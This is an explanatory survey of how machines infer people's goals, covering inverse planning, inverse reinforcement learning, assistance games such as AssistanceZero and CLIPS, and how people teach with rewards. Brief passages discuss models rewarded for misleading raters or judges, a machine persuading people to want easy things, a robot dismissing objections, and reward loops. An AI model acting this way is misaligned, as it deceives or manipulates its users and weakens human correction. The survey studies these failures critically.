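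The true explanation of a person's behaviour is probably longer, because it has to include that person's particular biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need to get such details right. However, the claim that the true explanation is longer is a conjecture, and the proofs assume a reasonable programming language, which nobody has managed to define.

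People routinely infer each other's goals and often agree, so something must narrow the possible explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. One candidate is the assumption that people choose the action with the highest utility, which would let a machine rule out the tea hater.

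Many methods for inferring goals assume that people make only random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. For example, a man trying to give up biscuits might eat one whenever the tin is on the table. After observing this twenty times, a machine that allows only for random mistakes will infer with confidence that he doesn't want to stop. Some researchers therefore model specific weaknesses, such as impatience, and infer them along with the person's preferences.

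More varied evidence becomes useful once we make an assumption like this. If we assume the woman plans sensibly, we can watch her after the cupboards have swapped places to tell whether she likes tea or prefers the far cupboard.

The machine can also ask the person what she wants. Assistance games, in which a machine helps a person whose goal it must infer, can include this option. Her answer is also behaviour, so the machine has to assume that it reflects what she wants. That assumption is safe enough when the question is about tea, but less safe when it is about her values, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions.

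### How far prediction can go

In 2018, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network to predict the behaviour of simple artificial agents moving around an 11-by-11 grid, without giving it a hand-written theory of how people plan. The network compressed an agent's behaviour in earlier episodes into a short list of numbers, then used the list to predict what the agent would do next. The researchers gave it no information about what any agent wanted. Yet when they limited the list to two numbers, agents with the same favourite object had similar pairs of numbers.

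They then built a false-belief test. An agent saw its favourite object, but had to visit another square before going back for it. While it was there, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent could see only two squares in each direction, so it missed some swaps, while the network's input covered the whole grid. When the swap happened out of the agent's sight, the network correctly predicted that the agent would head back to the old place. More surprisingly, the pattern was much the same when the network's training data included no swaps.

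A cruder rule, that distant events don't affect an agent's next step, would produce much of this pattern. The network's predictions look a bit like that rule, since they faded with distance and had no sharp edge where the agent's view ended. But a network trained on agents with different eyesight inferred from their past behaviour how far each could see, and adjusted its predictions. To make the network output beliefs directly, the researchers had to train it on the agents' own belief reports, and they doubted that this method would scale in its existing form. The experiment is old and its world was tiny, but it showed that at least some of what a false-belief test measures can come from learning to predict.

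A system trained to predict what people do should, in principle, learn to keep track of what they want and believe, because their behaviour depends on both and tracking them reduces mistakes. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) claims that language models of that time sometimes formed rough, partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions while predicting the next word.

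*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can recover this model from the agent's choices. Inverse planning infers a goal from behaviour and a model of the world, whereas here the goal is known and the model is inferred. The bound on the recovered model's error halves when the agent can handle plans four times as long.

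The original proof covered only environments that the agent can observe completely, and an agent cannot observe other people's thoughts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to environments that are partly hidden, and to agents whose choices are partly random. If people are part of the environment, the agent presumably needs some model of how they will respond. But the theorems are about agents that pursue goals, so they don't cover a network that only observes and predicts. A model of how people respond also doesn't have to represent their beliefs and desires separately.

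A model can predict accurately without learning the right explanation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a network learned to predict the paths of planets well, but when the researchers trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates why, reports that the forces failed to emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data. This evidence comes from planets rather than people, and a different network or different data might do better.

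Inferring goals and beliefs should matter most in unfamiliar situations. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) argues that theory of mind could help with rare events, for which there are few records to learn from. But he admits that a machine's theory of people may come from those same records. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on what past behaviour alone can reveal about an agent's behaviour in new environments, even if the observer can assume that the agent acts on a model of the world.

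### Routines

Much of what people do may be predictable without modelling their minds. You can usually predict what someone will do at a pedestrian crossing if you know that people wait for the green light and then go. Jha and colleagues built a method on this idea, in which a language model is given a few observed actions and writes many short Python programs that might have produced them. The method then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the programs that fit the actions, and uses the best ones to predict what comes next.

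They tested it in a grid world where ten people acted out ten routines, such as patrolling clockwise or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Another 25 people watched 20 steps and predicted the next five. The programs matched the human predictors' overall accuracy and beat behavioural cloning, inverse planning with a language model, and a language model asked directly. The programs were less accurate but still beat these alternatives when the researchers moved a scripted agent to a new layout and didn't let the method revise its programs.

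This is good evidence that short scripts can capture routines, but the participants had been told to follow routines. Inverse planning might have done better with people choosing their own goals. Human predictors were still much better on some tasks, including the pink blocks, where the goal was visible. The programs again predicted best in a more realistic household simulation, but the subjects were agents run by language models, and the method predicted only which of 19 tools they would use next. Forcing the programs into a rigid list of states made their predictions worse in that setting, and Jha and colleagues suggest that traditional inverse planning may suit such cases better.

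Scripts can also be hard to distinguish from goals. "Walk to the far cupboard at four" is clearly a script, but a program can also contain the instruction "go to wherever the tea is", which resembles a goal. Jha and colleagues note that if a belief is only a disposition to act in certain ways, then predicting a person's internal decision states amounts to inferring beliefs. They add that nobody has yet checked whether their programs resemble the way people think about each other.

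### A test that would tell them apart

Suppose several machines learn from a year of recordings in which the woman's tea never moves. Then someone swaps the tea and the coffee. In half of the trials they tell her, and in the other half she is out of the room and doesn't know.

A machine that has learned her habit predicts the far cupboard both times, so it gets the false-belief case right by accident. If it has learned only to follow the tea, it predicts the near cupboard both times. To get both cases right, it has to predict the near cupboard when she knows the tea is there and the far one when she doesn't.

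Rabinowitz and colleagues included both conditions, but their agents could learn of a swap only by seeing it. A harder version would change how she finds out, perhaps through a phone call or by noticing the coffee jar through a glass door. A machine that had learned "nearby changes matter" would fail to account for the phone call, while one that represented her beliefs should treat the call much as if she had seen the cupboard herself.

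This still wouldn't distinguish the tea lover from the tea hater who plans badly, because they behave identically. To tell them apart, the machine has to do something for the person, such as fetching a drink or warning her that the tea has moved, and somebody has to judge whether it helped. That judgement introduces the assumptions about people that the recordings could not supply.

The planet experiment suggests a similar test for a network trained only to predict where people walk. Researchers could give it a few examples labelled with what each person wanted, then check whether it correctly infers what people want in kitchens it wasn't trained on. If it needs thousands of labels, or its answers make sense in one kitchen but not the next, it was probably predicting paths without representing much about people's goals.

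## How can a machine learn what a person wants from what the person does and says?

Methods for learning what people want differ in how much they assume about the person. The simplest assume only that she is pursuing a goal and that the machine can observe her. Others assume that she knows the machine is there to help, or that she chooses her actions and words to show the machine what she wants. Each extra assumption lets the machine learn more from the same evidence, but if the assumption is false, the machine may misjudge what she wants.

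### Working out a reward from demonstrations

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each outcome, and the machine learns by trial and error to score highly. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine instead starts with demonstrations and looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be close to the best possible. Ng and Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000. Inverse reinforcement learning is much like inverse planning, but it usually infers a reward from a collection of expert demonstrations, while inverse planning usually infers a goal from a single episode.

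Suppose a woman often carries a full mug across her living room. The direct route takes four steps and crosses a pale rug, and the route round the rug takes six. She goes round nine times out of ten. Let each step cost 1 and crossing the rug cost an unknown amount *w*. If she chooses noisily but sensibly, as inverse planning assumes (with β = 1), the odds that she goes round are

exp(−6) / exp(−4 − *w*) = exp(*w* − 2)

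Setting this equal to 9 gives *w* ≈ 4.2, so keeping off the rug is worth about four steps to her. If the detour takes ten extra steps in another room, the odds that she would take it fall to about 1 in 330. A robot carrying her mug in that room should cross the rug, but one that had learned to copy her detours would go around it.

As with inverse planning, the robot can only find the right explanation if a programmer has listed it. Suppose a person avoids a rug because a dog sleeps there, but the programmer listed only the rug as something she might be avoiding. The robot will learn to avoid the rug, and will wake the dog when the dog moves to the sofa.

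Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, use a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to suggest the possibilities instead. Their robot records one to three demonstrations of a chore, and the model writes short Python programs, each a guess at what the demonstrator was trying to do. For example, a program might represent the goal of standing all the utensils upright in the pot in order of size.

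A planner then scores each guess by how sensible the demonstration would have been if the guess were right. It compares what the person did with other ways of doing the same job, because a detour suggests a hidden purpose only if a more direct route was available. Guesses that explain details also score higher. If someone keeps a mug upright all the way to a coaster, this would be a coincidence if the goal were only "put the mug on the coaster", but "keep the mug upright and put it on the coaster" predicts it. The vision-language model then uses the scores to revise its programs.

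The researchers tried this on four long sorting and tidying tasks with a robot arm, and the system found the demonstrator's intent in three. In new scenes with different objects and clutter, its plans were right 42 percent of the time after one demonstration and 57 percent after three. Without the planner's scores, the same vision-language model was right 10 percent of the time after three demonstrations. These figures are for plans in computer reconstructions of the scenes. The real arm also missed or dropped objects.

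Four tasks is a small sample, but Zandonati and colleagues found a similar gap in a simulated world of coloured shapes. After three demonstrations, the success rate was 59 percent with the scores and 22 percent without them. When the tasks also involved counting or conditional rules, the rates were only 24 and 14 percent.

### A shared goal that only one player knows

Once a machine has inferred a person's reward, it must still determine how to act on it. A robot that adopted the woman's reward as its own would try to get a cup of tea for itself. Inverse reinforcement learning also usually assumes that she is acting alone, although she might behave differently if she knew that a robot was trying to help.

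An assistance game includes both of them. Fern and colleagues (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) introduced versions of it, and the 2016 paper called its version cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define the game as follows. At each step *t* the world is in a state *s*, the human takes an action *a*ᴴ and the robot takes an action *a*ᴿ. Both try to maximise the same quantity:

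J = E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ × R(*s*ₜ, *a*ᴴₜ, *a*ᴿₜ; θ) ]

R is the reward for that step, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and E means the average over everything that could happen. θ stands for what the person wants. She knows θ and the robot doesn't, but the robot's score depends on it.

This gives the robot a reason to ask. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bringing the right drink gains 10 points, bringing the wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 1 because it interrupts her. If the robot thinks there is a 70 percent chance that she wants tea, fetching tea gains 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points on average. Asking first gains 10 − 1 = 9. The robot should fetch a drink without asking only if it is more than 95 percent sure that she wants it.

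Waiting can be worthwhile for the same reason. If she is about to get up and walk to a cupboard, the robot might lose half a point by waiting half a minute, but learn as much as it would by asking a question. A robot trying to score well also has a reason to let her correct it, because when she takes a cup out of its hand, she gives it evidence about θ.

These incentives last only as long as the robot is uncertain about what she wants. If the programmers left her real goal off the list of possibilities, the robot may become confident in a wrong one, stop asking, and treat her objections as mistakes.

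Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games also remove an incentive to deceive, because the robot's score depends on what the person wants, not on what she reports. That is true of the game as defined, but during training a developer has to calculate the score, which requires knowing θ or having a good substitute for it.

### People who are trying to be understood

A person who knows a helper is watching may choose actions that make her goal obvious. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), Fisac and colleagues built this into an assistance game in which the person acts partly to teach the robot what she wants, and the robot interprets her actions accordingly. "Pragmatic" comes from linguistics, where it describes how people use context and purpose to understand more than the literal words. The reasoning resembles the teaching equations of Shafto and colleagues, with the person's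 goal as what is learned.

Suppose a woman wants tea, coffee or plain hot water, and all three are equally likely. She has to start by filling the kettle if she wants hot water, but she could start with either the kettle or the teapot for tea, and with either the kettle or the grinder for coffee. If she chooses at random between equally good first steps and she fills the kettle, the probability that she wants plain hot water is 1 / (1 + ½ + ½), or 50 percent.

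The robot can learn more from seeing a person fill the kettle if she is trying to be understood. When a tea drinker reaches for the teapot, a simple observer is certain she wants tea, but when she fills the kettle, the observer is only 25 percent confident. If she chooses between the two actions in proportion to those confidence levels, she will start with the kettle only a fifth of the time. So will a coffee drinker, who could reach for the grinder instead. A robot that expects this and sees someone fill the kettle gives a probability of 1 / (1 + ⅕ + ⅕), or 71 percent, that she wants only hot water.

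The robot gets this benefit only if she was thinking of the robot when she filled the kettle. If she wasn't, 50 percent was the right answer and 71 percent is overconfident. The method therefore depends on whether people do demonstrate helpfully to machines, which experiments can test.

### Making sense of an ambiguous request

People rarely say everything they mean. Someone who has put three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives" wants three of each. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called CLIPS that infers what a person wants from both the request and the person's actions. In one test puzzle, a person tries to reach one of four coloured gems. The gems are often behind locked doors, and each door needs a key of the same colour. The person might ask "Can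 you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys.

CLIPS works in five steps.

1. For each gem, it works out a joint plan, meaning what the person and the assistant would each do if they were cooperating to reach it. It assumes that the person has such a plan in mind and follows her part fairly reliably.
2. It predicts what she might say under each plan. It takes the next few planned actions, keeps the important ones, such as picking up a key, and selects a few of them to form a command.
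3. A language model estimates how likely a person would be to phrase that command in the words she used.
4. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each plan, using the probability of her actions multiplied by the probability of her words.
5. The assistant takes the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the possible goals according to their probabilities.

The table shows the fourth step with invented numbers. The person has walked towards the left-hand doors and asked for the red key. To keep the example simple, there are three gems, and each was equally likely to be the one the person wanted before they moved or spoke.

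| Gem | Chance of this walk | Chance of these words | Probability from the walk alone | Probability from the words alone | Probability from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow (left, needs a red key) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 47% | 49.5% | 87% |
| Blue (right, needs a red key) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6% | 49.5% | 11% |
| Green (left, needs no red key) | 0.8 | 0.01 | 47% | 1% | 2% |

The assistant can't tell yellow from green by the walk alone, or yellow from blue by the words alone. Taken together, they make yellow clearly the most likely, so the assistant fetches the red key on the left.

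The assistant doesn't use its own behaviour as evidence of the person's goal. If it treated its inaction as part of her plan, it would conclude that she had a goal she could reach without help, and it would continue to stand still.

Tan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 gem puzzles and 25 household tasks in a simulator. They also showed gem puzzles to 100 people, who judged which gem the person wanted and how the robot should help. The table gives the results for the gem puzzles.

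| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Share of chosen help that was correct |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Human judges | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 |

A score of 1.00 for the true goal was impossible because the evidence in some puzzles fitted several gems. CLIPS also handled incomplete requests. When a person asked for one red key but needed two, it fetched both. When a person asked it to unlock a red door and there were two, it chose the door that led to both gems the person might want. On the household tasks, it gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone.

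The comparison with GPT-4V, a 2023 model that could read images, is out of date. GPT-4V received the rules and a single picture of the final position, so its low score may be due as much to poor spatial reasoning as to poor reasoning about people.

The more useful result is the gap between CLIPS and the versions that used only words or only actions, since those versions otherwise worked the same way. Even so, the researchers wrote the puzzles to include the kinds of ambiguity CLIPS was designed for, and the person it helped was a simulation that largely followed the kind of joint plan CLIPS assumed. CLIPS also couldn't ask questions. It chooses actions by averaging over the possible goals, without planning ahead for what it might learn, so it lacks one of the main benefits of an assistance game.

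### When nobody can list the goals

CLIPS considers every possible goal in turn, which is practical for four gems but not for everything a person might want to build, buy or write. Laidlaw and colleagues tackled this problem with an assistant for Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. The person sees a transparent blueprint of a house, but the assistant doesn't. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier assistance games. The two players share a score, gaining a point for each block either of them correctly places or removes and losing one for each mistake.

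Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this. The assistant lost points because its early guesses were mostly wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess, then uses these estimates to compare possible moves. The network learns in practice games with a simulated person, where the training program can check its guesses against the real blueprint.

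How well the assistant worked depended heavily on the simulated person it trained with. The researchers recorded five people building houses over 18 games. After three minutes, people building alone had finished 25 percent of the house. Simulated people that only maximised their score had finished about 80 percent, one that only imitated the recordings had finished 9 percent, and one that combined imitation with planning had finished 26 percent. Assistants trained with the combined kind worked best with other simulated people, and those trained with the score maximisers did worst.

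They then compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained using the first two steps of chat model training, which are learning to predict a large body of human work and then fine-tuning on examples of good assistance. The table shows the results with a simulated person.

| Assistant | Blocks the person placed or removed | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 240 | 2.3% |
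| Prediction, then fine-tuning | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen real players each built a house under four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They rated the helpfulness of the fine-tuned assistant at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Players were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high, for example, a player could break one or two of the extra blocks and it would remove the rest.

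This is the best evidence here that an assistance game can work with real people and a huge number of goals. It doesn't show that assistance games beat learning from human feedback, because the researchers left out that stage of training. They thought raters would find it hard to judge a single move, such as a step to the left. The fine-tuned assistant also had only nine games by a human expert to learn from, while AssistanceZero practised with a simulated partner and got exact scores. Part of AssistanceZero's advantage may come from that practice rather than from treating help as a shared game.

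People often change their minds while they talk. Someone planning a cake may start with "buy cake ingredients", then say it should be vanilla and serve twelve, then add that it can't contain dairy. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proposes open-universe assistance games, in which the person has a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change during the conversation.

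A system called GOOD describes a user's goals in ordinary sentences. After each exchange, a language model suggests new sets of goals that the user may have and discards unlikely ones. In one version, the model then compares the sets in pairs and picks the more likely one given the conversation. The system counts wins and losses and keeps the sets that win consistently. The system uses the sets it keeps to choose an action or its next question.

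Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and computer programming. In each area, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat a system that read the whole conversation or a summary of it, though at a somewhat higher cost per exchange. However, language models both played the users and marked the results. In a small check, human raters mostly agreed with the models about which methods were better. GOOD also did much better on a measure of how easily a reader could trace its actions to its goals, but the researchers say they expected this because the other systems didn't display any goals.

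A smaller experiment suggests that generating candidate answers is harder than choosing among them. The ranking method answered all 30 multiple-choice questions correctly when the right answer was among 20 candidates it was given. Asking a language model directly for the most likely candidate or for a list of probabilities worked only 56 to 63 percent of the time. But when a model had to generate the candidates itself, the ranking method's accuracy fell to 33 percent, slightly below the 37 percent that a model achieved by answering directly.

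Language models can also estimate how a person with a given goal would behave. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a person and a robot who built a structure together, each seeing only their own target view of it. A language model predicted what the person would do under each of four possible targets and compared these predictions with what the person did. Pairs took 5.2 steps on average when the robot inferred the person's target this way and 6.4 when it didn't. Only five people took part, so this is only weak evidence that the inference helps.

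### What a rating leaves out

Learning from human feedback works with a much simpler picture of the person. If a rater compares two answers, A and B, the usual assumption about their scores, *r*, is that

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*ᴮ − *r*ᴬ))

This is the noisy-choice formula from inverse planning with only two options. The method therefore models the rater as someone who usually picks the higher-scoring answer but sometimes makes a mistake. But it does not represent what the rater knows or who the answer is for, and it normally uses one scale for everybody.

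Ignoring who wrote a photo's label can lose information about what the photo shows. Suppose that a local who knows San Francisco would write "bridge" for only 10 percent of photos of the Golden Gate Bridge, but for 95 percent of photos of an ordinary bridge. A visitor who can't tell them apart would write "bridge" 95 percent of the time for both. If the visitor labels a new photo "bridge", the label gives no evidence about which bridge is in the picture. If the local wrote the label, it favours an ordinary bridge by 9.5 to 1, unless the local was writing for a small child and chose the simpler word.

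Ratings can hide purposes in the same way. Suppose half the raters are choosing captions for a travel guide and always prefer "Golden Gate Bridge", while the other half are choosing them for a picture book and always prefer "bridge". Each rater is consistent, but the combined data are split evenly, so the formula gives both captions the same score, as it would if no rater had a preference.

Developers can avoid this problem by stating in the prompt who the caption is for, since the score can depend on the prompt. The difficulty remains when raters have purposes that nobody wrote down, or when they approve of something they couldn't check. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful answers, which rewards a model for misleading them. A learner that kept track of what each rater could verify would give such approval less weight.

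Critics also argue that the usual procedure discourages machines from asking questions. If raters judge one answer at a time, a confident guess may score better than a clarifying question, even if the question would have led to a better result two messages later. This criticism applies to scoring single answers, and researchers have developed versions that score whole conversations.

A big practical advantage of ratings is that developers can collect them for almost any task without listing people's possible goals or building a simulated user. Laidlaw and colleagues outline how an assistance game might replace ratings for chat models. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another, which could see the task, would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then get no reward for fooling the simulated user, though it might still get some for fooling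 the judge. The simulated user would also have to behave enough like real people for the training to carry over to them, and the Minecraft experiments suggest this is hard even when the task is building houses.

### Do inferred preferences amount to values?

The systems described here infer the goal of a single task, such as a gem, a house or a cake. A value lasts from one occasion to the next, so learning it would take evidence from many tasks. A robot might infer that a man cares about other people's rest if it had seen him lower his voice near a sleeping guest and put off drilling until the neighbours were out. Most researchers who take this approach would represent what the robot learned as a preference, a ranking of outcomes that a reward function can express in numbers.

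Tan Zhi-Xuan, who also worked on CLIPS, and three colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that a ranking of preferences is the wrong target. A ranking shows which option someone would choose, but leaves out much of what a value means to them. Someone who values loyalty has an idea of what counts as loyal and can explain why a particular act was a betrayal. Values may also have no common scale. A person torn between a career abroad and caring for a parent may have no fixed rate for trading one against the other, but a reward function requires one. A theory based on satisfying preferences also doesn't specify which preferences a machine should refuse to serve. The paper proposes that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone affected should have a say in setting those standards.

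A defender of assistance games can reply that θ can contain more than likes and dislikes. Laidlaw and colleagues allow it to contain any information that defines the task, and Ma and colleagues note that it could include constraints. So θ could include a description of loyalty or the standards of a role. This partly answers the complaint about meaning, but the reward function still has to turn everything into a single number.

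The defender can also point out that a machine has to act, and so needs some way to compare its options. The machine could still leave the hardest comparisons to the person. In an assistance game, the robot can ask her, but it treats her answer as revealing a preference she already had, when she may have formed that preference while answering.

Ma and colleagues cite psychological research which finds that people construct many of their preferences while someone is asking about them, so their goals can change during a conversation. But if questions help to create preferences, a machine can influence what it is supposed to discover. Ma and colleagues define the reward as the number of current goals that the machine has satisfied, so a machine that tried only to maximise it could do well by persuading people to want things that are easy to provide. GOOD isn't trained to maximise this reward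 and hasn't been seen to do this, but the weakness remains in the definition.

The case for role-based standards is clearest when other people are involved. Suppose the man tells his robot to vacuum at six in the morning while a guest's baby is asleep. His preference is clear, and more evidence of what he wants won't settle whether the robot should obey. A standard such as "don't disturb guests without a good reason" addresses that question directly. To apply it, though, the robot still has to work out whether this guest would mind and why the man wants the vacuuming done so early.

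## How do people teach machines, and what do they assume the machine understands?

Any method for learning from people includes an assumption about how people teach. Early programs that learned from a person's rewards usually treated each reward as a score for what the machine had just done. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) tested this assumption with a video game in which 18 people trained a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie's learning method is now very old, but the experiment studied how the people taught.

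The players could drag the mouse up to send Sophie a positive message or down to send a negative one, and they could click on an object to show what the message was about. They couldn't give orders. Sophie's program ignored the clicks and treated every message as a score for what had just happened.

Seventeen players succeeded, but they used the messages for more than scoring. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray that was still on the shelf. They apparently meant "use that next", since an empty bowl on the shelf brings the cake no closer and so can't have earned praise for progress. If Sophie had just put the bowl down, the program would have counted the message as a reward for putting it down.

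About 70 percent of the messages were positive, and most players sent more positive than negative messages even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. Some players said they thought Sophie would learn better from encouragement. Others may have stopped sending negative messages because Sophie didn't visibly react to them.

The players were also working out what kind of learner they had. Many stopped clicking on objects once they noticed it made no difference. They sent more messages as training went on, and several explained that they had realised the messages were helping. This was sensible, but it didn't suit the program, which benefits most from early rewards.

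A robot can instead give people a proper way to offer guidance. In *Social Learning Mechanisms for Robots*, Thomaz and Cakmak describe a robot called Leonardo that explored a puzzle box and accepted suggestions about what to try. With nine human teachers, it reached its first goal after 3.6 actions on average, compared with 11.2 alone. But it learned more tasks alone (10.4 against 7.6), including some the teachers hadn't thought of teaching.

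### Praise as a message

Suppose a woman is teaching a robot to reach its charging dock, three steps away past a coffee table. She gives it 1 point for each correct step and takes off only half a point for each step back round the table, because she doesn't want to be harsh. Going straight to the dock earns 3 points and ends the lesson. But the robot can also take two correct steps, go back round the table in two steps and start again. Each lap earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, and there is no limit on the number of laps.

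If points lose 5 percent of their value with every step of delay, going to the dock is worth about 2.9 points and circling forever about 5.8, so a robot that maximises its score will circle. If points lost a quarter of their value at each step, the robot would go to the dock (2.3 points against 1.8 for circling), but the steeper discount would make it bad at longer tasks.

To prevent this with rewards alone, the woman would have to make sure that no loop in the room earned more praise than scolding. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier researchers often ran into such loops when their programs treated human feedback as reward. The loops are more likely when a trainer praises as generously as Sophie's players did.

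The woman meant her points as "yes, like that", not as something to collect. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, compared these two interpretations using a virtual animal-training task. If people expect a learner to maximise its reward, they should avoid creating loops of actions that earn a net reward. If they expect it to read each reward as a comment on an action, they needn't worry about the total. People's feedback fitted the second account better, both when they judged isolated actions and when they trained an animal over time. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) came to the same view in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*.

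The same action can also earn praise from one trainer and a scolding from another, depending on what the learner did before. MacGlashan and colleagues asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers had fixed the dog's behaviour in advance. For the first two runs, each trainer's dog either walked straight through the green squares, took a long way round, or took the shortest permitted route. On the third run, every dog took the long way round, and the researchers compared the feedback trainers gave for its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50.

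They propose that people's feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

Q is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then behaves as usual. V is the total reward it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. Praise then means that the action was better than what the learner normally does.

| What the dog did on the first two runs | Average feedback on the same step | What the advantage predicts |
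|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | +9.8 | Positive |
| Took the long way round | −18.3 | Zero |
| Took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 | Negative |

The formula matches the first and last rows but not the middle one, where people scolded a dog that always takes the long way, even though it was doing no better or worse than usual. They may have expected some improvement by the third run. The difference between the last two rows wasn't statistically significant, so we can only be confident that people praised the step when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise.

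Trainers tend to stop praising a behaviour once the learner has mastered it. This causes trouble for programs that expect the same action to earn the same feedback every time. One such program, TAMER, chooses whichever action it expects the trainer to like most. It doesn't try to maximise total feedback over time, so it gains nothing by going in circles to collect more praise, but it can unlearn a mastered behaviour when the praise stops.

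MacGlashan and colleagues designed a program called COACH that makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback. Stronger feedback causes a larger change, and without feedback the likelihood stays the same. In the coffee table example, the scolded steps would become less frequent and the circling would stop. They used COACH to train five behaviours on a small robot.

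Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can learn worse behaviour than it should under three kinds of feedback, including the advantage feedback it was designed for. They proved that a modified version converges under all three, meaning its learning settles down. This is useful because new trainers don't usually tell the robot which kind they are giving.

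### Showing and doing

People also change their behaviour when they demonstrate a task. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people performing a task with people trying to teach it. In one experiment, 60 people moved around a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty for stepping on it, which gave eight possible sets of rules. The participants knew the rules and earned two cents a point.

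One group earned money only for their own moves. The researchers told the other group that a learner would watch their path and then play on a different grid, and that they would also be paid for the learner's points. This group visited more of the safe colours and sometimes walked in loops over safe tiles. An observer could infer from the loops that those tiles were harmless, even though the loops did not help the player reach the goal.

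Ho and colleagues found that even standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes the demonstrator is not trying to teach, learned more from these deliberate demonstrations. However, the participants thought they were teaching another person. They might have demonstrated differently for a robot, particularly if they doubted it would understand the purpose of a loop.

### When the robot misjudges whether someone is teaching

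Work on pragmatic value alignment assumes that people choose their actions partly to inform the machine. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask what happens when that assumption is wrong. They call a person "literal" if she just does the task and "pedagogic" if she chooses her actions to teach. They also call a robot literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of person it assumes she is.

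In one example, a robot watches a person to find out whether it may walk on the grass. The grass and the pavement are equally good routes. If the grass is off limits, the person always takes the pavement. If it is allowed, a literal person chooses either route at random, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

Suppose both robots initially think the grass is as likely to be allowed as not, and she then takes the pavement. The literal robot now gives a probability of ½ / (½ + 1), or one in three, to the grass being allowed. The pedagogic robot is certain that it isn't, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed.

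In an invented scoring scheme, a robot loses 10 points for getting the rule wrong and 1 point for asking the person. After seeing her take the pavement, the literal robot is unsure enough to ask, but the pedagogic robot never asks. The table gives the average loss over both possible rules.

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 0.5 | 0 |
| Literal person | 0.75 | 2.5 |

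If the literal robot is wrong about the person, it asks an unnecessary question, but the same mistake may lead the pedagogic robot to permanently avoid a lawn it had no reason to avoid.

Milli and Dragan prove that the order of these four results is the same in any game where the person and the robot share a score, which includes assistance games. Write H₀ and H₁ for the literal and pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ for the literal and pedagogic robot, and U for their shared score. Then

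U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first step holds because the pedagogic robot is, by definition, the best partner for a teacher. The second holds because the teacher chose her actions to suit a literal robot, so she does at least as well with that robot as someone who isn't teaching would. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for someone who isn't teaching.

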